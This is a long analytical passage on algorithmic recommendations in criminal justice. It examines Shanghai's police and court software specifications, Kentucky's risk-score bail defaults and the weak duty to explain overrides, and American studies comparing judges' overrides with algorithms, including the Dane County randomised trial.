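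The second document, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *用户需求书* ("user requirements"), describes an upgrade of the police case-management system, due within 12 months of the contract. The bureau ordered tables of key elements for dangerous driving, theft and intentional injury. The software fills in the table, and officers can tick some elements by hand. The table appears when an officer drafts the paperwork for a coercive measure (such as detention, bail or arrest) and again when a superior reviews it. When the police send the case for prosecution, the same data go into the electronic case file.

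The superior therefore starts from the same table as the officer. If the software had wrongly recorded that Li stole the phone from a home, a more serious form of theft, both might overlook the error. Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator. The bureau also wants a legal officer to review important documents, which would be a better check if the legal officer read the file before the table.

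The police software should also recommend an offence for each suspect and draft requests for detention or bail. In December 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers had built an "AI prosecutor" and tested it with the procuratorate of Shanghai's Pudong district. It could identify eight common offences from a description of the case, with a claimed accuracy of 97%. If the researchers measured accuracy against the charges that prosecutors had brought, the figure shows only how well the software imitated prosecutors. Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand, so past cases contain few examples from which software could learn when a charge is wrong.

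The reports described a test, and neither of the 2026 documents mentions the machine. Five of the machine's eight offences are among the twelve in the prosecutors' upgrade, but the upgrade's software drafts a report for a prosecutor to confirm. The prosecutor still decides the charge, although a finished draft may be hard to disagree with.

### Alerts as performance measures

The police upgrade also includes an alarm for improperly granting bail to a repeat offender. Police regulations already forbid bail for such suspects, with exceptions for reasons such as serious illness, pregnancy or an expired time limit, so the alarm enforces an existing rule. The bureau lists three other bail alarms, for repeated bail, the wrong choice of unit to supervise the suspect, and failure to collect travel documents. None of the four detects when police keep a suspect in custody who should have been given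 bail. An officer who is unsure whether an exception applies can avoid these alarms by not granting bail.

The Shanghai Public Security Bureau also plans to rank its branches by the share of alerts from its warning models that they close, which discourages officers from simply ignoring alerts. The specification does not specify whether a branch can close an alert by explaining why no change is needed. If it can, a branch that receives 100 alerts, 20 of them mistaken, could correct 80 decisions and explain the other 20. If it can't, the branch could close every alert only by changing all 100 decisions, including the 20 that were right, and the ranking would reward obedience rather than good judgment.

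Another planned index is the share of detained suspects who are later arrested. If a branch detains 100 people and prosecutors approve the arrest of 60, its rate is 60%. A high rate may mean the branch detains people only when it has good evidence. But if the branch had released 20 of those 60 on bail because bail was enough, its rate would have fallen to 40%. If the bureau treats a higher rate as better, it will penalise branches for using bail as the law intends.

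In traffic accident cases, the bureau sets out a fuller duty to explain. An officer who receives an alert about an overdue or neglected case must check it, then either complete the missing step or submit an account of the situation. Supervisors follow up on the account and re-examine the case, and if they find a violation, they demand an explanation and record it. The duty is reasonable here because anyone can check whether a deadline has passed. The same procedure would be riskier for a prediction of social danger, which nobody can verify when the alert arrives.

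Judges will receive alerts too. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）* specifies a system due by the end of 2026, and most of its alerts concern procedure and the drafting of judgments. The 39 alerts for criminal cases include warnings that a judgment omits the defence lawyer's arguments or that the court has not told a defendant about the right to appeal. Some checks go beyond procedure and drafting, including one on the size of fines for theft.

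Judges mark each alert as helpful or unhelpful and choose a more specific reply, such as that they have checked and corrected the point. If they leave low-risk alerts unanswered for too long, the software can start forcing the messages on them. The High People's Court will monitor how promptly each court responds and publish an honour roll of leading courts. Judges have to reply either way, so rejecting an alert takes hardly more effort than accepting it. However, a reply chosen from a list shows little of the judge's reasoning, and the defendant does not receive it.

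### Faster cases and more accepted sentences

The best available evidence on the 206 system's effects comes from Wu and Lin's *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), which examined three uses of the system. Using data from Shanghai's procuratorate, they found that cases handled with the system's help took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentence recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

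A judge's acceptance of a recommended sentence does not prove that the sentence is correct. In plea leniency cases, the Criminal Procedure Law tells courts that they should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation unless it is clearly inappropriate or another exception applies, so judges may accept sentences they would not have chosen. Judges can also consult the same system as prosecutors, and it may well recommend the same sentence to both. Even judges who never open it will tend to agree with software trained on their own past verdicts.

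The difference could also come from the choice of cases. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, and the software has no effect on either rate. If 86% of the cases with AI support are simple, the acceptance rate for that group is 75.8%. If 52% of the other cases are simple, their rate is 65.6%. These invented assumptions reproduce the published figures exactly. Prosecutors might well use the software more often for routine drink-driving cases than for disputed frauds. That would also make the handling times look better, although a tool that finds precedents quickly probably does save some time. In their summary, Wu and Lin do not explain how cases were divided between the two groups.

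They also write that the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention. Any test of this claim has to account for national policy, because the Supreme People's Procuratorate was telling prosecutors to arrest fewer people. By its figures, the share of suspects in custody before prosecution fell nationwide from 54.9% in 2018 to 26.7% in 2022, including in places without the 206 system.

More worryingly, Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts of the case might have justified a different one. A duty to explain overrides would do little about this anchoring, because a prosecutor whose own estimate has already moved towards the machine's number sees no reason to override it.

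The second concern was that officials could avoid responsibility. If a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor can blame the algorithm, the developer or the judge. Only a prosecutor who followed the recommendation has this excuse, so deferring to the system is safer even where no rule requires prosecutors to explain an override. Wu and Lin think better procedures could reduce many of these risks. They suggest that judges form an initial opinion before consulting the system, and that the defence also have access to it.

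### Must judges explain why they reject the machine's advice?

In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Other news outlets repeated the claim. The newspaper drew on an article by Xu Jianfeng, who headed the Supreme People's Court's information centre, in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The story was about the national network of court software, so it is not evidence of a rule specific to the 206 system. A newspaper's account of an official's article is also weaker evidence of a legal duty than the text of a rule.

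Chinese judges have a similar-sounding duty to respond to "guiding cases", which the Supreme People's Court publishes and lower courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes. Under the court's 2020 guidance, a judge must state in the judgment whether the court follows a guiding case, and why, if a prosecutor or a party relies on it. One of the alerts in the Shanghai High People's Court's 2026 specification concerns this response. The parties can read the explanation and use it in an appeal, and anyone can look up the guiding case. If a judge explained a response to a software recommendation only in an internal file, the parties could not read the explanation, use it in an appeal or look up the recommendation.

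The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's claim that judges must consult the software in every case and justify each refusal. The opinion prohibits AI from replacing judges, however far the technology advances, and allows its output to serve only as a reference. Judges remain responsible for their decisions, and they may choose whether to use AI assistance and stop using it at any time.

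According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the opinion is the principal guidance on AI in Chinese courts. But it is written for the judiciary and gives no comparable freedom to a police officer who receives an alarm or a prosecutor who disagrees with a draft. It also sets a target for every court to have AI support by the end of 2025, which puts court leaders under pressure to show that their judges use AI.

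Judges may also feel pressure because the opinion lets courts use AI output as a reference when supervising them. The High People's Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that compares each actual sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold were 30% and the platform predicted ten months for a thief like Li. A six-month sentence would trigger a warning, but an eight-month sentence would not. Even if no rule required written reasons, a judge who thought six months was right might expect questions about it and could avoid them by choosing eight.

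## Kentucky's duty to explain bail decisions that depart from a risk score

Kentucky gives judges a risk score when they set bail, and since 2011 it has also recommended a decision for most scores. Bail determines whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home, so it is a detention decision. Kentucky is useful for studying override rules because researchers can compare decisions made with the same score before and after the recommendations began.

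House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. Kentucky legislators passed it in response to sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population since 2000. The law was about 150 pages long and covered policing as well as bail. It made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Money bail is a sum that defendants must deposit to leave jail, and they get it back if they attend court and stay out of trouble. The alternatives are release on recognizance, which carries no financial penalty, and an unsecured bond, under which the defendant owes money only after misconduct. Kentucky outlawed commercial bail bonds in 1976, so defendants who lack the money for bail cannot pay a company to post it for them.

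The new section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), ordered courts to release low-risk defendants in one of these two ways. The rule for moderate-risk defendants was the same, except that the court also had to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. The section referred to the risk that a defendant "poses" and did not mention a score. By 2014 the Kentucky Revised Statutes also required courts to consider the pretrial risk assessment at this point. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) dates that duty to the 2011 law itself. Because the rule referred to the risk a defendant "poses", a judge who thought a defendant with a moderate score was likely to flee could argue that the default did not apply, which is more comfortable than admitting a departure from it.

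### How the score worked

The state's pretrial services agency built the score, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, by fitting a regression model to its own records. The model predicted whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. The agency then reduced the model to 12 yes-or-no questions. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

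Suppose police arrest Ray, a warehouse worker, for stealing tools, a felony of the lowest class. He moved to the county five months ago. He has a pending shoplifting case and a misdemeanour conviction, and he has missed a court date in a misdemeanour case.

| Fact that adds points | Points | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past year | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
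| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| Another case already pending | 7 | 7 |
| Missed court in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court in a criminal traffic case | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
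| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

Ray's 13 points put him at moderate risk, so the law recommends releasing him without money bail. If the warehouse had dismissed him last week and he had no other support, he would have 14 points, which is high risk, and the law would make no recommendation. Pretrial officers told judges the risk level but not the point total, so the judge would hear "high" without knowing that Ray was one point above moderate.

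Some of the points depended on luck. To verify an address, an officer had to use the defendant's phone to reach five people who could confirm it, so a defendant whose friends did not pick up could get the same two points as one who had missed court. The weights were also recent. Until 18 March 2011, a pending case counted for 5 points and a missed court date for 4, and high risk began at 13. Ray would have been moderate risk under those rules, with 11 points if he had his job and 12 if he did not, assuming somebody had agreed to vouch for him.

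The statistics did not require the legislature to draw its line at 14. About 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate bands, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail before the law, so the legislature was asking them to become far more lenient. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their earlier practice would have covered only scores below 4.

### A few words on the telephone

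Judges in Kentucky usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer called a judge, read out the charges, the police account of the incident and the risk level, and got a decision within a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the case. To override the recommendation, the judge had to give a reason, but according to Albright, a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

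A case in The Intercept (2020) shows how weak the grounds for calling a defendant a flight risk could be. Police in Hardin County arrested a 29-year-old man for third-degree burglary in 2018, when the state was already using a later score. He had a record of theft and drug charges but no violent ones, and the assessment put him at moderate risk. The authorities treated him as a flight risk partly because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, and his bail was $15,000.

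House Bill 463 did require written reasons in some cases. Defendants who could not pay bail earned a credit of $100 towards it for each day in jail, and the court had to release them once the credit covered the full amount. The court could deny the credit to a defendant whom it found to be a flight risk or a danger, but it then had to document its reasons in a written order. The section required no other written reasons, so a judge could depart from the release default without writing anything.

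A separate section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) went further for drug defendants whose offence would normally lead to probation. Courts had to release these defendants without money bail unless they found the defendant to be a flight risk or a danger, and a court that refused release had to explain why in a written order. Neither section required courts to send the order to a supervisor or set any consequence for a poor explanation.

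Officers told the court when a defendant had not posted bail after 24 hours, and the judge could then lower it. But unpaid bail triggered this review regardless of the judge's original reason. According to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, nobody oversaw whether judges used or rejected the assessments. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required courts that refused release to a drug defendant to have clear and convincing evidence of risk and to give written reasons "specific to the defendant". The main section on pretrial release still contained no such wording in 2025.

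This was a very weak duty to explain. "Flight risk" is the legal conclusion, and it leaves out the fact that led the judge to it. A useful explanation would have mentioned the hour's drive to Louisville, which a defence lawyer could then have challenged.

### A small rise in releases

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson published the first thorough evaluation of House Bill 463 in 2018, as *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, she found that judges significantly changed the kind of bail they set after the law, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits. By 2016 more than half of the initial gain had disappeared, according to Criminal Legal News. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial had both increased.

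Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points under the law, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises their work, adds that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants.

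Easier bail terms do not always lead to more releases. A defendant who has $500 to post for bail will go home either way, so replacing his money bail with an unsecured bond only saves him the deposit. The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Some of the people who would have been easiest to release therefore never reached the jail, which complicates comparing release rates before and after 2011.

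The rise in missed court dates and arrests does not prove that the score predicted badly. Almost any increase in releases will produce more of both, because people in jail cannot miss court or commit a burglary. Defendants with no deposit at stake also have less reason to turn up. But supporters of risk assessment had hoped for a better trade-off. In a well-known simulation, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime. Their estimate does not directly apply to Kentucky, because judges still made the decisions there.

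### The same prediction with a new recommendation

When an agency introduces a score and a recommendation together, nobody can tell which one changed the decisions. Albright noticed that Kentucky introduced them separately. The scoring method stayed the same from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, and judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011. The new law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not for high-risk ones.

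She compares two theories of why a recommendation might matter. In one, it affects judges only by giving them information about the defendant's risk, so judges who already knew the risk level should not change their decisions. In the other, a recommendation reduces the blame on a judge when a released defendant misbehaves, because the judge can point to the legislature. Lenient decisions should then become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stay the same for high-risk ones.

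Invented numbers can illustrate her model of the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of being unable to pay money bail and a 15% chance of misconduct if released without it. The judge counts keeping him in jail as a loss of 1 and being blamed for his misconduct as a loss of 4. Money bail has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and lenient bail 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release him lowers the loss from blame from 4 to 3, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.45 and the judge chooses it, while still believing the risk of misconduct is 15%. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge for misconduct by a defendant who had posted money bail, since the judge had at least been strict.

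Albright tested the theories on more than 130,000 first bail decisions, leaving out offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards that rate rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60% for defendants who scored 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from 18% for those who, like Ray, scored 13.

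These results are hard to explain if recommendations only convey information. But House Bill 463 also made discussion of the risk level compulsory, where it had been optional, so some of the change might have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright therefore looked at defendants on either side of the two cut-offs, who differed little in their actual scores.

| Estimated gap in lenient bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law |
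|---|---|---|
| Moderate over high (13 against 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Low over moderate (5 against 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 |

The gap at the 14-point cut-off existed before the law because the labels differed and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. The law widened it by 6.2 percentage points. At the lower cut-off, both groups got the same recommendation, so the gap there reflects only the label. That gap was 7.9 percentage points when the label was optional and 9.9 once it was compulsory, which implies that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9).

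That leaves a fifth of cases in which the label itself could have been new. Albright calculates that being called "moderate" instead of "high" raised the chance of lenient bail by at most 8.1 percentage points, and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation alone therefore accounts for an increase of between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely for people near the cut-off.

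She also checked the most obvious cases, people with a score of zero whom police had arrested for a misdemeanour. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though a judge hardly needs a label to see that someone with a clean record and a minor charge is low risk.

### Blame and the other explanations

Kentucky elects its judges, so they have reason to worry about a released defendant ending up on the news. But "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. She also cites New York judges who told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The example is anecdotal and from another state, but her theory predicts this behaviour.

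Albright's test is strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that they work by shielding judges from blame. The Kentucky recommendation came from a statute that ordered courts to release people, and a judge may have become more lenient simply because she thought she ought to obey it. Albright's figures cannot distinguish that motive from a wish to avoid blame.

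The duty to explain is another possible cause, but its effect can't be isolated in the data either, because it began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants. Judges had to give a reason for money bail but not for release, which made money bail slightly more burdensome, as overrides are in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Giving a court employee a two-word reason can't have been much of a burden, so I would not expect it to account for most of a 15-point change, but nobody has measured its share.

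The period before the law was also short, less than three months, because the agency had changed the weights in March. Albright found no sign that the two groups of defendants were already diverging, but a gradual drift would have been hard to detect in so few months. Drift is unlikely to explain most of the change in June, because that change was abrupt.

### Race and the moderate label

In an earlier study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges did not apply the new default equally. They were more likely to override the recommendation to release for Black defendants labeled moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same label. In Criminal Legal News, Stevenson says judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants.

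The main alternative explanation is geography. Suppose judges in a mostly white county follow the recommendation in 60% of cases, and judges in a county with more Black residents follow it in 40%. White defendants will then do better statewide even if every judge treats the two groups identically. Albright found that this did happen to some extent, because judges in whiter counties responded more to the law. But she still found a difference between Black and white moderate-risk defendants when she compared decisions by the same judge in the same period.

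Stevenson's 2018 study found no effect of the law on racial disparities in detention once she allowed trends to differ by region. The two findings are compatible, since Albright examined the type of bail and Stevenson examined who stayed in jail. Judges can set harsher bail for Black defendants without changing the detention figures much if many of those defendants manage to pay.

Even a comparison within one judge's decisions can miss the influence of the police account of each incident. Judges heard these accounts on calls, and the court data do not record what was said. If the accounts tended to describe more serious conduct by Black defendants, accurately or not, judges could have been responding to them. At the time, the judges' forms also showed the defendant's race, which the state has since removed.

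The pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. A two-word spoken reason such as "flight risk" would not have exposed it, because those words sound equally plausible for a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same 13 points.

### Did judges ignore the recommendation?

Ashley Spalding, research director of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told Criminal Legal News that judges often disregarded the assessments. Stevenson's results also suggest this. Albright's work suggests instead that judges responded strongly to the recommendation, though her figures show how both can be true.

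Of every 100 defendants at low or moderate risk, judges would have released about 31 without money bail before the law and about 46 after it. The recommendation and whatever came with it changed 15 of the 69 decisions that would otherwise have been harsh, which is a large effect for advice. But judges still overrode the recommendation for the other 54. People could conclude that judges deferred to the recommendation or that they ignored it, depending on which of these two numbers they look at.

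The studies also measured different things over different periods. Albright's data stop in June 2013, while Stevenson followed cases for about three years longer, long enough to see the effect fade. Judges may have felt that a recommendation protected them less from blame after a few released defendants made the local news, or they may have learned that colleagues who overrode recommendations faced no consequences. Either explanation would fit the decline, but the studies do not show which, if either, is correct.

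Kentucky's experience therefore gives little reason to fear that requiring a reason will lead officials to follow the machine, at least where giving one takes no effort and nobody reads it. There is equally little evidence that such a duty makes officials accountable. Neither Stevenson nor Albright could say whether the 54 overrides were correct. The default did push judges in the direction the legislature had chosen, and if legislators were right that judges had been too strict, some deference was what they wanted.

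### Taking the judge out of the decision

Kentucky's next reform removed judges from the release decision in some minor cases, which left no overrides to explain. Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in a programme that automatically released low-risk people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright compared eligible defendants with others in the same county before and after the change.

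The share of eligible defendants released on recognizance more than tripled, rising by 50 percentage points. Eligible defendants spent over 40% less time in jail before trial, but their rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Their rate of new arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court appearance.

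Money bail had some effect on behaviour. Among defendants who no longer had to pay it, Albright estimates that 12% of those who would otherwise have come to court failed to appear, and that 4.6% of those who would otherwise have avoided arrest were arrested again. But 47% of the people spared money bail got out within a day when they would not have done so before, even though bail was typically only a few hundred dollars. The policy produced the releases the state wanted, but whether it was worthwhile depends on how one weighs a missed hearing against a night in jail.

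### The rules in 2026

Automatic release has been mandatory in Kentucky since January 2017, according to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, a 2026 presentation by Darcy, who runs the state's pretrial services. It now covers low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. Staff must check every defendant against the criteria and may call a judge about bail only for those who do not meet them.

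In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its own risk score with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation that uses nine risk factors. If a defendant does not qualify for automatic release, a judge must still hear about the case within 24 hours of booking. According to Darcy, the judge receives the citation with the police narrative, a report with the risk scores and a recommendation, the defendant's court history in Kentucky, and any record from other states. This is more than judges heard in the 2019 sample calls that Albright describes, and it gives them more material for a proper explanation if they are asked for one.

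As of January 2025, the Kentucky Revised Statutes required courts to consider the risk assessment and kept the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the section still required a written order only when a court denied release under the daily bail credit. The default also applied only to defendants whom pretrial staff could interview, assess and identify, so a defendant who refused the interview might lose its protection.

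Override rates from before and after the programme are not comparable, because automatic release takes many of the easiest cases away from judges and leaves them those with more serious charges or higher scores. Judges may therefore reject a larger share of recommendations now even if their attitude has not changed.

House Bill 327, which Representative Nima Kulkarni sponsored in the 2026 session, would make much of the advice binding. It was still a proposal on 12 February 2026, when the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Local Government Mandate Statement* (2026) assessed its cost to local government. Similar bills failed in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Under the bill, courts could use money bail only for high-risk defendants who might miss court, pose no danger to the public and do not face a violent or sexual charge. Courts could no longer use it to protect public safety or to keep someone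 in jail.

Most low- and moderate-risk defendants facing misdemeanours or the lowest class of felony would be released without paying bail. For more serious combinations of charge and risk, the court could hold the defendant until a detention hearing, and in some cases would have to. At the hearing, the judge would consider factors listed in the bill. A judge could not set money bail for a defendant like Ray, at moderate risk and charged with a low-level felony, whatever the reason.

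## Whether overrides improve decisions: two studies of American bail judges

A duty to explain makes overriding more work, so it will probably prevent some overrides. Whether that improves decisions depends on which overrides it prevents. Suppose judges make 100 overrides, 40 that correct a bad recommendation and 60 that replace a good one with a mistake. If the duty stops half of each kind, it prevents 30 mistakes and loses 20 corrections, so decisions improve. If 60 of the 100 had been corrections, the same duty would have made decisions worse. Ideally, the duty would deter only judges who lack sound reasons for overriding.

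Two studies of American bail judges measured how good the judges' overrides were. Judges in both studies could reject the machine's recommendation, and neither study describes a duty to explain why.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's pretrial agency gave the judge a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The agency recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing all others, often with regular check-ins.

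The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from the pretrial officer. Judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended.

Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Slightly more than half of the overrides were still towards detention, because the algorithm recommended release much more often. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they could not pay money bail, so some overrides towards detention may have happened because a judge overestimated what a defendant could afford. The recommendations did influence judges, as the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage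 points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because she predicts a different risk or because she uses a different cut-off for release. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimated the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested) if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cut-off will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. If her rate is lower, she is better than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

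This comparison also avoids the dispute over how to weigh wrongful releases against needless detentions. When the number of releases is fixed, each released defendant who misbehaves takes the place of one who would have behaved, so a judge who makes one fewer wrongful release also makes one fewer needless detention. That is an improvement whatever relative weight one gives to the two mistakes.

### The missing outcomes

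Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved outside. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that every detained person would have behaved well or that every one would have misbehaved.

The researchers could not assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. A judge may have detained a man because of something alarming in the report, in which case he was probably riskier than the released people who resemble him in the data.

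The researchers' solution relies on how the court assigned its judges. The court operated day and night, and about 60 judges rotated through its shifts. People arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Every judge therefore faced a similar mix of defendants, so differences in their results came from their decisions.

A judge who released everyone whose score was below a certain cut-off would see how that whole group behaves, including the kind of people other judges would have detained. If no judge is that lenient, the researchers can estimate the group's misconduct rate from judges who release different shares of it. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct by 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The researchers repeated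 this at a range of cut-offs to estimate what the misconduct rate would be at different release rates if judges followed the algorithm.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judge. This requires little extrapolation for defendants with low scores, because some judges released all or nearly all of them, but more for those with high scores. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

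### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the main analysis, about 90% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm at the same release rate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The other 10%, or about six judges, did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% and 10% shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

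They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The margin of error is about 28 percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

The comparison with a lottery depends on a surprising estimate that about 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the judges had released everyone. Among the 83% who were released, the figure was 15.9%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done either, which would make them safer than the people who were released. But a small error in the 14.7% would change that result a lot. Within the margin of error, the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

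A lower misconduct rate can also come with a higher number of incidents. If all of 100 defendants were released, about 15 would commit misconduct, compared with 13 when judges release 83. The city would have to decide whether freeing 17 more people was worth one or two more missed hearings or arrests.

Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half as well, so the differences between judges were not just luck. However, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who was good, so an agency that wanted to exempt its best judges from an override rule would have trouble identifying them.

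Different aims do not seem to explain why some judges appear bad at predicting misconduct. These judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. They might also have accepted more misconduct in return for racial fairness, but judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

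### What the better judges used

To find out what made some judges better, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the better group contained everyone else. The better group is therefore broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and probably includes some who did not.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the data that the algorithm used. They differed in how they used the rest of the report. Weaker judges were much less likely than better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom the pretrial officer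 had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, although those facts did predict misconduct.

The researchers also built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so they were probably adding something useful that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which means they would have made better decisions by following their own usual pattern every time.

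Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than better judges to set money bail for defendants with the same score, even though the report did not include the defendants' finances. Better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

Some of the noise in judges' decisions came from other defendants' cases. Judges occasionally heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. In the four shifts after a judge's first such case, the release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points among weaker judges and hardly changed among better ones. Across all judges, the harsher decisions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants.

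In a survey, 28 of the judges rated the importance of various factors in their decisions about whether to set money bail. Better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The sample is small, but the answers fit the pattern in the court records.

These findings are a problem for a duty to explain overrides. A supervisor would probably accept an out-of-state address as a good reason to fear that a defendant will not return, but the weaker judges in this city tended to give it too much weight. A judge who detained a man because she was still shaken by yesterday's homicide case might not even know that was why, and would probably write a more acceptable reason on the form.

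### The Dane County trial

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the algorithm's recommendation, so the study cannot show what they would have done without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, allows a comparison of judges' decisions with and without a risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

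The county used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky adopted in 2013. It scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A formula combines these with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a written promise to return.

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the scores for all of them. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age on which they were based. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or earlier offences.

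Because the researchers know what the tool recommended in both groups, the trial supplies the baseline that agreement rates usually lack. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give counts for 1,891 cases, from which one can calculate the override rates:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
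| Signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
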